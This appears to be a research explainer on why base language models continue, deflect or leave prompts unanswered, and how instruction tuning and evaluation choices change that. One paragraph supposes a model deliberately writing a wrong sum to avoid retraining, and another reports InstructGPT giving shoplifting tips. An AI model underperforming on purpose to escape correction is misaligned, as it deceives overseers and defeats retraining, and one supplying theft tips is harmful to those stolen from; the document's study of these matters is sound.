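# How pretrained language models avoid answering before instruction tuning, and what post-training put in place of avoidance

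## What a pretrained model does with a prompt, and what counts as evasion

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Software can write whole pages by repeatedly drawing from those estimates. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of documents, which is the longest stage of training. The result, before any post-training, is called a base model. Post-training covers everything done afterwards to shape how the model responds to people, and it turns the base model into a chat assistant.

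A base model often doesn't answer a question. It may instead write more questions, the small print of an exam sheet, the next post in a forum thread, or "I don't know". The text a model writes after a prompt is called its completion, and a completion can continue the page very well and still be useless to the person who asked.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. If a document is a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives it the probability

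$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make the collected documents as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

over the whole collection. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. The tokens of a question weigh as much as the tokens of its answer, and a mistake that a textbook quotes weighs as much as the correction below it. Most of the material is ordinary web text: in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, Barolo reports that 85.3% comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages.

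To produce a completion, the software runs the model on the prompt, gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the $k$ most probable tokens. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "What is the capital of France?" a base model gives 0.35 to a line break that leads into another quiz question and 0.25 to "Paris". The model would then never answer under greedy decoding, but would answer immediately about one time in four under sampling. The decoding method can therefore affect how often a model answers, even though it doesn't change what the model has learned.

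One token in the vocabulary marks the end of a document, and the model learns to predict it like any other. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, write each step as a draw $Z_t \sim q(\cdot\mid G_t, X)$, where $X$ is the prompt, $G_t$ is the text written so far and $Z_t$ is either an ordinary token or the end token. The length $N$ is the first step at which the end token is drawn, so $N=1$ is an empty completion. When sampling keeps only the top $k$ tokens, the end token can be drawn only if it is among them. Base models therefore keep generating text more often than their post-trained versions do. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the base models they tested hit the limit in up to 4.3% of runs, depending on model and task, and the post-trained versions almost never did.

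In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists of facts and recorded what they did after completing a list. Some models emitted the end token, some changed the topic, for example by starting a new list, and some continued the same paragraph until they reached the token limit. A completion that answers the question and then moves on to a new one still counts as an answer.

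A zero-shot prompt contains only the request. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before it. For instance, it might give "Rome" as the capital of Italy and "Madrid" as the capital of Spain, then leave the capital of France blank. The examples don't change the model's parameters, only the text it has to continue. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that even without examples, a base model may well continue "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" with "Paris", because the prompt resembles a common text pattern. It is harder to get the same fact as a data record with one exact field name and no other text, because pretraining never specifically penalized ignoring such constraints.

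### From pretraining to post-training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Other developers use mid-training to prepare models for work with software. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes 100-billion-token runs with agent traces, which are records of a model calling tools and getting results back.

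Post-training usually opens with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, set out the differences. Each training item pairs a request $x$ with a good response $y$. A chat template wraps the pair in special markers, one to open the user's turn and another to open the assistant's. And the loss counts only the response:

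$$L_{\text{IT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Preference training then takes two responses to the same request and raises the log-probability of the one that people (or a model of their judgments) ranked higher, relative to that of the other. In verifiable-reward training, the model writes responses $o$ to a question $q$, a program checks them, and training raises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(q,o)]$, where $R$ is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

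Many recent models labeled "base" have already been trained on instruction data. Arcee AI says in *Trinity Large*, its announcement of a new model, that most such releases include some, and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists instruction data in the second phase of pretraining itself.

Chan and colleagues describe pretraining as optimising for linguistic plausibility, meaning statistical likelihood given the context. Post-training optimises for responses that meet a standard such as correctness or helpfulness. The two often coincide, since the likeliest text after a question in a good textbook is its right answer. But good textbooks also print wrong answers on purpose, so a base model given a multiple-choice question might continue "C. The answer is incorrect because…". Chan and colleagues found passages of this kind in the open corpus used to train an earlier Olmo model, including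 one that walks the reader through a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis. They describe an instruction-tuning set as containing only responses that are meant to succeed.

### Evasive completions and their neighbours

An evasive completion is a fluent continuation that doesn't do the requested task. The term describes the text and doesn't imply that the model intended to evade. Several other outcomes look similar or get the same label but need different explanations.

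The test set in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) includes the request "Make the addition of 24427 and 7120". The sum is 31,547. If a base model continues with "Make the addition of 31889 and 402", as if it were writing the next line of a worksheet, the completion is evasive. If it writes "31,447", the completion is a failed attempt, because it has the form of an answer but is wrong.

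Deliberate underperformance can produce the same wrong answer. A model that adds reliably might deliberately write "31,447" after reading in its prompt that the developers will retrain any model with good arithmetic. To establish that this happened, a researcher has to show that the model's errors depend on the consequences of doing well. A single wrong sum or evasive completion is not enough.

Refusal means declining a request because it is judged improper, whether or not the model could fulfil it. An example is "I can't help with finding a private person's home address."

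The remaining two outcomes are abstention and fabrication. A model abstains when it gives no definite answer because the question has none or the answer is unknown. It fabricates when it lacks the knowledge and presents specific false statements as fact. In one prompt, Ivgi and colleagues ask for manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, an invented artist. Replying "I know of no artist by that name" would be abstention, while confidently listing titles would be fabrication. Fabrication is the only one of these outcomes that a hurried reader would mistake for a successful answer.

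Published results do not always separate these categories. Zhou and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Their avoidant class includes "non-conforming" text that doesn't answer the question, replies that decline for lack of knowledge, and replies that decline on ethical grounds. These correspond roughly to evasive completions, abstentions and refusals. Their incorrect class combines failed attempts and fabrications. Their avoidance rate is therefore an upper bound on the rate of evasive completions, though most avoidant replies from base models are non-conforming text.

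Scoring software can also record no answer when the model gave one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was asked for a direct answer inside a box but usually wrote the answer without the box, so a strict scorer could not read it. In the same paper, 20.0% of one DeepSeek model's replies under a particular prompt had a box with no answer in it, and a more lenient scorer would not have helped. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) handles the problem by tracking format failures separately, as the share of replies with no answer tags or no valid integer inside them.

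The worst distortion of this sort comes from the Olmo 3 work. When Ettinger and colleagues added chat markers to mid-training data, the resulting model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had started to print the markers in its output, and the team attributes the fall mainly to the answer parser failing to handle them. The zero is therefore not evidence of evasion or inability.

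It is just as easy to make the opposite error and count an answer where there is none. Evaluation software often extracts the first letter of a reply and ignores the rest. Chan and colleagues note that a base model may write "C" and then continue with a question about whether the above answer is true or false, which makes the "C" part of a second exam question. The software still records "C" as the model's answer.

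### A cue test and a difficulty test

Two simple experiments help to tell why an answer is missing.

The cue test keeps the question and adds a signal that an answer comes next, such as the word "Answer:" or a few solved examples. If the model then does the task, it already had the ability and had continued the original prompt as a different kind of text.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each model received every question on its own, then inside a short description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, then inside the chat format of the Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply had the form of an answer, however poor, or merely continued the text. The conversational frame raised the share of answers for the Llama and DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3-Base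 had the lowest share without it. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a frame, so adding one could not raise their share.

That judge counted attempts, so to measure accuracy Liu and colleagues drew eight replies to each question under the best-suited frame. Every model found correct solutions often enough for them to conclude that all of these base models could already do some of the mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that older models, GPT-3 davinci and the early LLaMA base models, also had some ability on easy items, but only carefully chosen prompts brought it out. With a suitable format, a base model can outperform its post-trained version. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version used for completion scored 0.116 higher than the instruction-tuned version used through its chat interface, and it did better on every type of fact.

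A positive result on the cue test is strong evidence, but a negative one is weak because the cue may be wrong for the model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five mathematics benchmarks when given bare questions, 23.8% when four solved examples came first, and 0.0% inside the conversational frame that had helped Llama. Chan and colleagues raise another problem with solved examples: the model may copy surface features, such as the output format or how often each option letter appears, and produce something that looks like an answer without doing the task. It makes sense to try several cues before concluding that an ability is missing, and to check the answers as well as count them.

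The difficulty test does the reverse, holding the format fixed and varying how hard the question is, to see whether non-answers become more common as questions get harder. If their rate stays level, something other than difficulty determines it.

Zhou and colleagues did this at scale, on GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023. Their five task sets included adding numbers of one to 100 digits, solving anagrams of three to 20 letters and naming the largest city within a given distance of another. For each set they found a feature that matches what people expect to be hard, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it to the percentage of people expected to fail. They gave the models every item in 15 phrasings. As difficulty rose, correct answers became rarer, but avoidance on the whole did not become more common. The few correlations between difficulty and avoidance were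 weak, and those that the paper lists for the GPT family were in post-trained models. In some other cases avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept growing.

This is evidence against the idea that base models avoid questions because the questions are hard, at least for that generation of models and those tasks, but it isn't conclusive. A weak model that gives non-answers to almost every question can't give many more on the hardest ones, so its avoidance rate may stay flat even if difficulty does cause avoidance. Difficulty is also hard to isolate, because harder questions tend to be longer, contain more notation and look more like exam papers or research articles, which changes the kind of document the prompt seems to begin. Addition isolates it best, since little changes except the digits, but harder sums still make the prompt longer.

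Together the tests have four possible results.

| Does a cue get the task done? | Do non-answers rise with difficulty? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The prompt passed for another kind of text, and the ability was present |
| Yes | Yes | Harder questions look more like text that carries no answer, and a cue overrides this |
| No | Yes | Avoidance tracks difficulty; ability or knowledge is probably missing |
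| No | No | Undecided: an unsuitable cue, a task beyond the model at every level, or a scorer that misses answers |

### Three hard cases

Cheng and colleagues gave three base models a prompt asking for an original and creative solution to the problem of Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a full course load. The base version of Gemma-3-12B continued, "There will be partial credit for good ideas that might just work", and then explained how the judging would work. It wrote a marking scheme and gave Clara no advice. This is genre drift, in which the continuation treats the request as part of another kind of document. The natural cue to try is a line reading "Sample solution:". If sensible advice for Clara follows it, and if marking schemes turn up as often after easy assignments as after hard ones, the case belongs in the top row of the table. The results for Llama and DeepSeek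 under a conversational frame make that the best guess, but it is still a guess for this completion, which Cheng and colleagues offer as an illustration without reporting how often such completions occur.

Now suppose someone asks for a proof of an unsolved conjecture and the model writes "This is open." Adding the cue "Proof:" would probably produce several paragraphs in the style of a proof with a hole somewhere in the middle, so the task would still not be done. If "this is open" also appears more often under research problems than under exercises, the result falls in the third row. The reply is then a correct abstention and the best thing the model could have written. The same reply to a standard textbook exercise would be an evasive completion if the model writes a sound proof once the cue is added.

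The wording of the request matters too. If the person had asked whether anyone had proved the conjecture, "this is open" would be the answer. That answer can also be outdated, because a model's knowledge stops where its training data stop. Barolo's example is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 with data up to September 2024. If somebody solved a problem between those dates, it would still be open in all of the model's training data, and no cue would fix the outdated answer.

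An empty completion fits the definition, though awkwardly, because it has no text to call fluent. The model predicts the end token as it does any other, and a document that stops in the right place is fluent. Cheng and colleagues found that base models frequently returned nothing when a programming prompt ended with the marks that close a block of code, probably because those marks so often come at the end of a page in the training data. The researchers removed the marks so that the models would write the program. This reverses the usual cue test by removing a misleading signal instead of adding a helpful one. The closing marks don't depend on how hard the program is, so the top row again seems right, although Cheng and colleagues did not vary difficulty to check.

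Models do not always fall silent for this reason. The chat version of Llama 3 70B sometimes cut its lists of facts short, which Ivgi and colleagues interpreted as abstaining. Researchers can infer very little from a blank or truncated reply until they change the prompt and test the model again.

### Whether a base model can evade anything

An obvious objection to this vocabulary is that evasion presupposes a task. Nobody trained a base model to carry out tasks, so it has none to evade.

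Chan and colleagues give the most careful argument for it, though their own target is the practice of grading base models on reasoning. They imagine medical image classifiers trained only to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. Someone tests the classifiers on predicting the patient's sex and finds that they do worse with older patients. This doesn't show that such classifiers are biased in predicting sex, because they were never trained to predict it and any ability they have to do so is incidental. In the same way, they argue, a base model's output can't be treated as a sincere attempt at a correct answer. When the right answer is missing, the model may lack the ability, or it may not have been following the instruction. They call this uncertainty the "instruction-following confound".

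They back this with an experiment on 13 base models. One set of 7,600 prompts had the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where the continuation "Sam made dinner" is valid. A matching set swapped the second sentence for "Sam made dinner", after which "Ann had lunch" does not follow. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with whichever clause had not yet been repeated. A simple copying pattern can account for this, which illustrates how a model can produce valid inferences and fallacies in the same way. The experiment included no post-trained models, so it cannot show that post-training removes the pattern. People also commit this fallacy in print often enough that we might expect a good predictor of text to reproduce it.

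The word can still be used despite the objection, because it describes the result for the reader and doesn't imply a motive. Someone typed a request and got a page of fluent text that did not answer it. Two people can read the completion and compare their judgments on this, whatever the training objective was. The objection does rule out concluding from this alone that the model could not or would not answer. That conclusion needs separate evidence, which is why the cue test exists. Chan and colleagues accept something similar when they describe methods that steer base models into following instructions as possible ways of controlling the confound.

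The objection also weakens as base models change. Chan and colleagues consider the presence of instruction data in pretraining, but argue that pretraining still does not deliberately exclude faulty reasoning, whereas post-training selects for success. That seems right for a web-scale corpus, but it is harder to defend for mid-training sets like the one behind Olmo 3, parts of which Ettinger and colleagues filtered with programs that check whether the answer is correct. Developers call both DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen2.5-7B base models, but when Liu and colleagues gave models bare questions, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate and Qwen2.5-7B answered every question. It is fair to say that a model like DeepSeek-V3-Base was never trained to do tasks, but that may no longer be true of Qwen2.5-7B.

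## Continuing the request, or the user's side of the conversation, instead of answering

A base model that doesn't answer a request often writes more of it instead. The request serves as the opening of a document, and the model writes the next few lines, which contain no answer. The best-known examples come from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Small open base models from 2024 and 2025 still produce similar completions.

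### More of the same request

In the mildest form, the model extends the question. Cheng and colleagues gave three base models the prompt about Clara, the overworked pre-med student, and Llama-3.1-8B continued, "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" This repeats the prompt's request for a solution, as if the model were the person who set the exercise. Qwen3-8B wrote, "In order to entice donors, you would like to take the following approach:", which is a stranger continuation because Clara has no donors. It reads like a line from a fundraising case study, and the published sample ends at the colon.

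A base model can also continue the material that comes with a request instead of doing what the request asks. In 2022 OpenAI published completions from GPT-3 beside those of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. One prompt asked for a shopping list and then gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini, ending where the cook sprinkles on the last of the cheese. GPT-3 wrote the next step, baking the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. Another prompt asked for one encouraging and one worrying trend from a news report on American jobless claims. GPT-3 wrote three more paragraphs of the report, with new statistics and a quotation from an economist whom the original never mentioned. A completion like this can both evade the request and contain fabrications. Both prompts put the instruction first and the material last, so the completion starts right after a recipe or news story that could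 easily go on.

Given only a short instruction, GPT-3 several times wrote more instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, includes the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more instructions, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. A French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece produced three more story requests in French, each with a new hero. A prompt that defined "serendipity" and ended "Use the word in a sentence" produced three new definitions of the word, each followed by the same instruction.

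When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 wrote a list of other questions, including how to get out of paying for a car and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. This output is harmless and could pass for a refusal, but GPT-3 did not decline the request. InstructGPT answered the same question with shoplifting tips.

The moon-landing prompt became the standard illustration. Fortune (2022) and Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) both used it on the day of the announcement, and Axios took it from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. Both outlets wrote that GPT-3 "might" respond this way. Their articles add no evidence, since they repeat the same prompt.

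OpenAI's other samples are a little more informative because the researchers described how they chose some of them. The shopping list, the jobless claims and "serendipity" belong to a set of five prompts that OpenAI picked out of 15 to show a range of tasks, without selecting among the completions. GPT-3 left those three tasks undone. It answered three numbered questions about a news article in the fourth, and wrote a long health article that half answers the question in the fifth. Five prompts chosen for variety are too few and too selective to show how often GPT-3 fails to answer, but they suggest that the moon-landing completion was not an isolated case.

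GPT-3 did better when the prompt ended where an answer would naturally follow. The numbered questions came at the end of their prompt, after the article. Another prompt gave Python code for finding prime numbers and ended with "Description:", and GPT-3 began with a sound description of the code before drifting into a tutorial that contained mistakes. The "serendipity" prompt was an exception, because GPT-3 wrote more definitions even though the instruction came at the end.

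### Exam sheets, changes of genre and blank pages

The marking scheme, with partial credit, that Gemma-3-12B wrote for Clara's problem is the kind of text found in an exam paper. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on French-to-English translation and noticed that it sometimes wrote blanks or underscores in place of the English, as if leaving room for a student's answer. Exam papers reliably print questions without their answers, so both continuations are good predictions of what an exam paper would contain.

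Other completions turn into a different kind of document. OpenAI also gave GPT-3 the frog story prompt in Swedish. GPT-3 first wrote a follow-up assignment about how the character settles into his new life, which would still fit a writing class. It then wrote questions that belong in a personal questionnaire, first about whether the reader regrets anything and then about what the reader's future wife will look like.

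The half-answered health question is harder to classify. The prompt began with "ELI5", internet shorthand for "explain like I'm five", and was about the cause of the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress. GPT-3 wrote "ANSWER:" and a promise of a full answer, then a web article with a statement of its goal, a list of causes of anxiety that included financial problems, and eventually a paragraph on the fight-or-flight response. The response drifted from a simple explanation into an article too difficult for a five-year-old, but a patient reader could still extract an explanation from it.

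A completion can be empty, like those Cheng and colleagues got when a prompt ended with a closing code fence (the three backticks that end a block of code). Their published coding results come from prompts without the fence, so readers can't tell from them how common the empty completions were.

In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models on causal reasoning, including base models such as GPT-3 davinci and Llama 2, and sorted failures into 12 types. Empty responses, repetition and failure to follow instructions each have their own category, separate from calculation errors and faulty reasoning. The basic prompts end with a cue such as "Answer (Yes or No?):", so models that left a blank did so despite being cued to answer. A request without a cue might well produce more empty responses.

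The length of a completion matters in less extreme cases too. Cheng and colleagues found that a base model's longer completions usually carry less information per token, as measured by how uncertain the model is about each next token. Post-training raised the correlation between length and information per token in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in eight of those it changed the correlation from negative to positive.

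A page of near-identical assignments would fit the base-model pattern. Once GPT-3 has written "Use the word in a sentence" twice, a third repetition is easy to predict. But Cheng and colleagues did not sort completions by form, so the contribution of evasive text to their result is unknown. Their measure also does not account for whether the text is correct or useful, and a long, varied answer can be entirely wrong.

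### Ruling out the wrong continuation

Reynolds and McDonell, writing for people who could control GPT-3 only through the wording of their prompts, warn against imagining the model as one person. Its probabilities cover the ways that any person might have continued the text, in any context that fits it. If a prompt could come from a worksheet, a novel or a forum, the completion may read like any of them. A prompt should therefore be consistent with the continuation the user wants and also, in their words, "*inconsistent* with undesired continuations".

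Their example begins "Translate French to English: Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". They report that GPT-3 most often fails by continuing with another French sentence, which makes sense because nothing in the prompt marks where the French text ends. The table lists their revisions to the prompt one at a time.

| Prompt | Unwanted continuation that still makes sense |
|---|---|
| "Translate French to English:" and then the French sentence | More French, as the next sentence of the passage |
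| The same, with a line break after the French | More French, if the passage runs over several lines |
| "Translate this French sentence to English:" as the opening | More French is now odd, because the prompt mentions only one sentence |
| Quotation marks around the French as well | More French, if the passage is a dialogue with several quoted lines |
| "French:" and the sentence on one line, "English:" alone on the next | Hardly anything except a translation |

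Each change rules out a kind of document in which more French would be a normal continuation. The last version, which Reynolds and McDonell call the "simple colon" prompt, needs no instruction. They also tried a longer prompt in which a "masterful French translator" flawlessly translates the phrase.

They compared the prompts on two sizes of GPT-3 using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. With the larger model, the simple colon prompt scored 33.3, compared with 18.7 for OpenAI's zero-shot format and 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten solved examples. With the smaller model, the colon prompt scored 23.5, which beat the zero-shot format's 15.9 but fell just short of the 25.1 achieved with ten examples. They tested only one language pair, which they attributed to limits on time and money.

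An average like 18.7 could come from poor translations or from good translations mixed with French text. Reynolds and McDonell examined the output and found that the zero-shot failures were often "catastrophic", meaning that GPT-3 had not attempted a translation. If the translations it did attempt were as good as those from the colon prompt, and everything else scored zero, a rough estimate is that 44% of the sentences went untranslated, since $1 - 18.7/33.3 \approx 0.44$. The true share could be quite different, because the colon prompt may also have improved the translations. Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without the unattempted items, which would show directly how much they lower the average.

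Solved examples also constrain a prompt, but a single one can make the output worse. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered the larger model's score from 33.3 to 27.6. The output showed that GPT-3 had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story, and the example's content had leaked into the translation. A long series of unrelated French and English pairs is unlikely to be a story, so the most likely continuation is another pair.

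The same method works, in principle, on the moon-landing prompt. The instruction could easily be one item in a list of assignments. Adding "Answer:" makes a list less likely, but the text could still be a worksheet with a blank under every item. Putting the heading "Sample answers" at the top makes a blank unlikely. A more thorough revision replaces the instruction with the start of a story: "Last night my six-year-old asked me what the moon landing was. I told her that". The last sentence is unfinished, and another assignment would not complete it. The continuation might still not explain the moon landing, since the parent could have told her that it was bedtime.

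OpenAI's researchers used a heading in a similar way when they tested whether GPT-3 could identify which noun a pronoun refers to. Their prompt opened with "Final Exam with Answer Key". The answer key makes the answers part of the document, whereas a final exam alone would be likely to continue with more questions.

### Writing the next user turn

Many prompts label each speaker, for example with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" on its own line after it. Pretraining data contain many pages in this format, such as interviews, chat logs and FAQs. Like "English:" in the translation prompt, the second label leads the model to answer, because a reply normally follows it. Without that label, the user's message may be unfinished, so the model may add a second paragraph to it or write another message from the same person.

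The labels also affect what happens after the reply. Take an idealised page with $n$ questions, each followed by its answer. Every answer except the last has another question after it, so a question follows an answer in a fraction

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

of cases. For a page with ten questions that is 90%. A model that had learned such pages perfectly, and could not tell how far down the page it was, would write a new question after nine answers in ten and the end token after only one. It would then answer its own question and write another. A few-shot prompt strengthens the effect. After six solved examples and a seventh answer, an eighth question is the obvious next line.

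This is why a base model can answer correctly and then invent a conversation. Such a completion still counts as an answer, but some automatic scorers take the last number in the text as the model's answer, and that number may belong to a question the model made up.

Evaluators deal with this by setting stop strings, which Barolo describes as strings that halt generation as soon as the model produces them. For a prompt with speaker labels, the evaluator might choose a line break followed by "User:". After adding each token to the completion, the software checks whether the text now ends in the stop string. If it does, the software stops the model, cuts off the string and passes the rest to the scorer. The model itself has not changed and would have gone on writing both sides of the conversation, but a person who sees only the trimmed text cannot tell.

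A badly chosen stop string can cut too much or too little text. If it is a blank line, it cuts a two-paragraph answer in half. If it is "User:" and the model labels the next speaker "Human:", the invented conversation stays in. If the stop string is "Q:" and the model responds to a question by immediately writing another, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing, the software cuts the output at its first characters and logs an empty completion. Anyone counting evasive completions then can't tell from the log whether the model wrote another question or nothing at all.

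Post-trained chat models make the opposite mistake of replying to text they should continue. Cheng and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence to complete, sending it through the chat template as a user's message. A base model would have completed it without difficulty, but the chat models often commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted.

### Models that play the user

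A base model that sometimes writes the user's next message might seem well suited to simulating a user. Developers want simulated users to test assistants in long conversations without hiring people, and they usually instruct a chat model to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compares this practice with training a model for the role.

UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, with about one and eight billion parameters, were trained from base versions of Llama to predict the user's messages, whereas instruction tuning teaches a model to predict the assistant's replies. The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations, of which 343,951 were used for training. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out the details. The models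 learned to predict the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction was a special token that ends the conversation.

The team measured perplexity to see how well each model predicted what people type. Perplexity equals $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the pretraining loss on a set of real user messages and $N$ is the number of tokens in them. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The figures below are for models that were given the summary of the user's aim. PRISM is a set of 8,011 conversations not used in training.

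| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 29.09 | 53.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat version | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

The base models predicted real user messages worse than the chat versions did, on both sets and at both sizes. A base model can produce a line that looks like a user's message, but it predicts what people type to chatbots rather poorly, so it would be wrong to think of it as a natural user that hasn't yet learned the assistant's part. Some of the gap may come from the format, if the conversations carried chat markers that the base models had rarely or never seen. Naous and colleagues don't separate that effect from the rest.

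Base models were the better starting point for training user models. Starting from the chat versions instead led to higher perplexity at both sizes and text that looked less human. A detector of AI-written text gave the 8B user model an average human-authorship score of 80% when it started from the base version and 57% when it started from the chat version, compared with 90% for real users. User models trained from chat versions were slightly better at sticking to the user's aim, at 97.75% against 94.65%. The team concludes that base models are neutral and that post-training can take them towards either the user or the assistant role.

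Chat models that were prompted but not trained to act as users had trouble staying in the role. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who really wanted to know would not supply it. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 38.85% of 2,000 such cases, while UserLM-8b did so in 93.95%. In most of the remaining cases, GPT-4o answered the question itself. The chat models also hardly ever ended a conversation. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and premature endings, they scored between 1 and 15, while UserLM-8b scored 64.

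The abstract sums this up as "better assistants yield worse simulators", which is stronger than the results support. The paper compares a larger and a smaller chat model from each of two families on six measures. According to the text, the larger Llama is ahead on one measure and GPT-4o is ahead of GPT-4o-mini on two. In the paper's table, however, the larger model is ahead on three of the six in both families, although two of Llama's three leads are under a tenth of a point. GPT-4o did do far worse than GPT-4o-mini at staying in role (38.85% against 80.20%). A fairer summary is that a stronger assistant is not reliably a better simulated user, and the authors say much the same elsewhere.

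The team also tested each simulated user in 650 conversations based on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% of them when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to UserLM-8b's more realistic behaviour, such as rephrasing, varying the pace and adding demands. But in the mathematics tasks, UserLM-8b also passed on only 76.5% of the pieces of information needed to solve the problem, while GPT-4o passed on 97.1%. The assistant's score was 46% with UserLM-8b and 85% with GPT-4o on those tasks, a much larger gap than in programming, where it scored 63% and 70%. Real users also forget to mention things, so the omissions may be realistic, but part of the drop probably reflects problems that nobody could have solved from what the simulated user had said.

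### Which forms have measured frequencies

The evidence for most of these forms consists of examples. No one seems to have published how often base models lengthen the question, add similar questions, write exam instructions or invent user turns. Cheng and colleagues say that base models "frequently" fell into completion traps on their story prompts, and use the same word for the blanks after a code fence. Reynolds and McDonell say "often" and "most common". These reports deserve some weight because they come from people who read a lot of output, but they can't be used to compare forms or models.

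The existing figures either combine these forms or measure something related. Liu and colleagues' judge separated answers from mere continuations but did not record the kind of continuation. Zhou and colleagues' avoidant class combines non-conforming text with abstentions and refusals. The share of runs that reach the token limit measures how many completions did not end, but not what they contained. There is a precise figure for how often GPT-4o fails to stay in the user's role, but that is the opposite failure, and it occurs in a post-trained model.

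A proper count would not need much new computing. Cheng and colleagues drew 100 completions for each of 100 prompts on every task, or 10,000 per model and task. A similar set would be large enough, and could be sorted by hand or with a second model as judge. Whoever did the count would have to keep the raw text from before any stop string was applied, so that an invented question isn't recorded as a blank. They would also need a rule for completions like the anxiety article, where two careful readers could disagree about whether the question was answered.

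## Deferring, declining and saying "I don't know"

A base model can also respond to a question without answering it. It may say it doesn't know, send the reader elsewhere, promise an answer that never comes, or refuse because the request is improper. People often do these things in writing, so a model that predicts their writing well will sometimes do them too.

### Four kinds of deferral

The simplest kind of avoidance is admitting ignorance. Davis (2022) asked GPT-3 for the name of the prophet Amos's mother and got "I don't know", a sensible reply because the Bible doesn't name her.

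A completion can also send the reader elsewhere, as forum posts do when they point to an older thread. In *GPT-3*, a blog post about prompting for fiction, Arram Sabeti (2020) gave the model a heading for a story from a fan fiction site. One completion opened with "[I found this story here .]", which reads like text from a web page with its link missing, but GPT-3 then told a story.

Promises to answer are harder to judge. A forum user who writes "I'll post the full solution tonight" may never come back, and a base model can reproduce the promise and then produce the end token. Qwen3-8B's completion about donors, which broke off after "the following approach:", might be an example. But the promise is broken only if the model ended the document itself. If a token limit or an editor cut the text, the answer might have come next.

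"I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a refusal when a user has asked for bomb-making instructions, because the objection is to the request. In reply to a hard integral, the same words are more likely an admission that the model can't solve it.

Researchers have measured how often base models admit ignorance or refuse. The lost link and the unfinished approach are single examples, with no figure for how often either occurs.

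### Serious answers to nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) questioned GPT-3 using OpenAI's suggested prompt for question answering. The prompt contained five examples, each with a question after "Q:" and a full-sentence answer after "A:". The questions, one about life expectancy, three about American presidents and one about baseball, all had definite answers.

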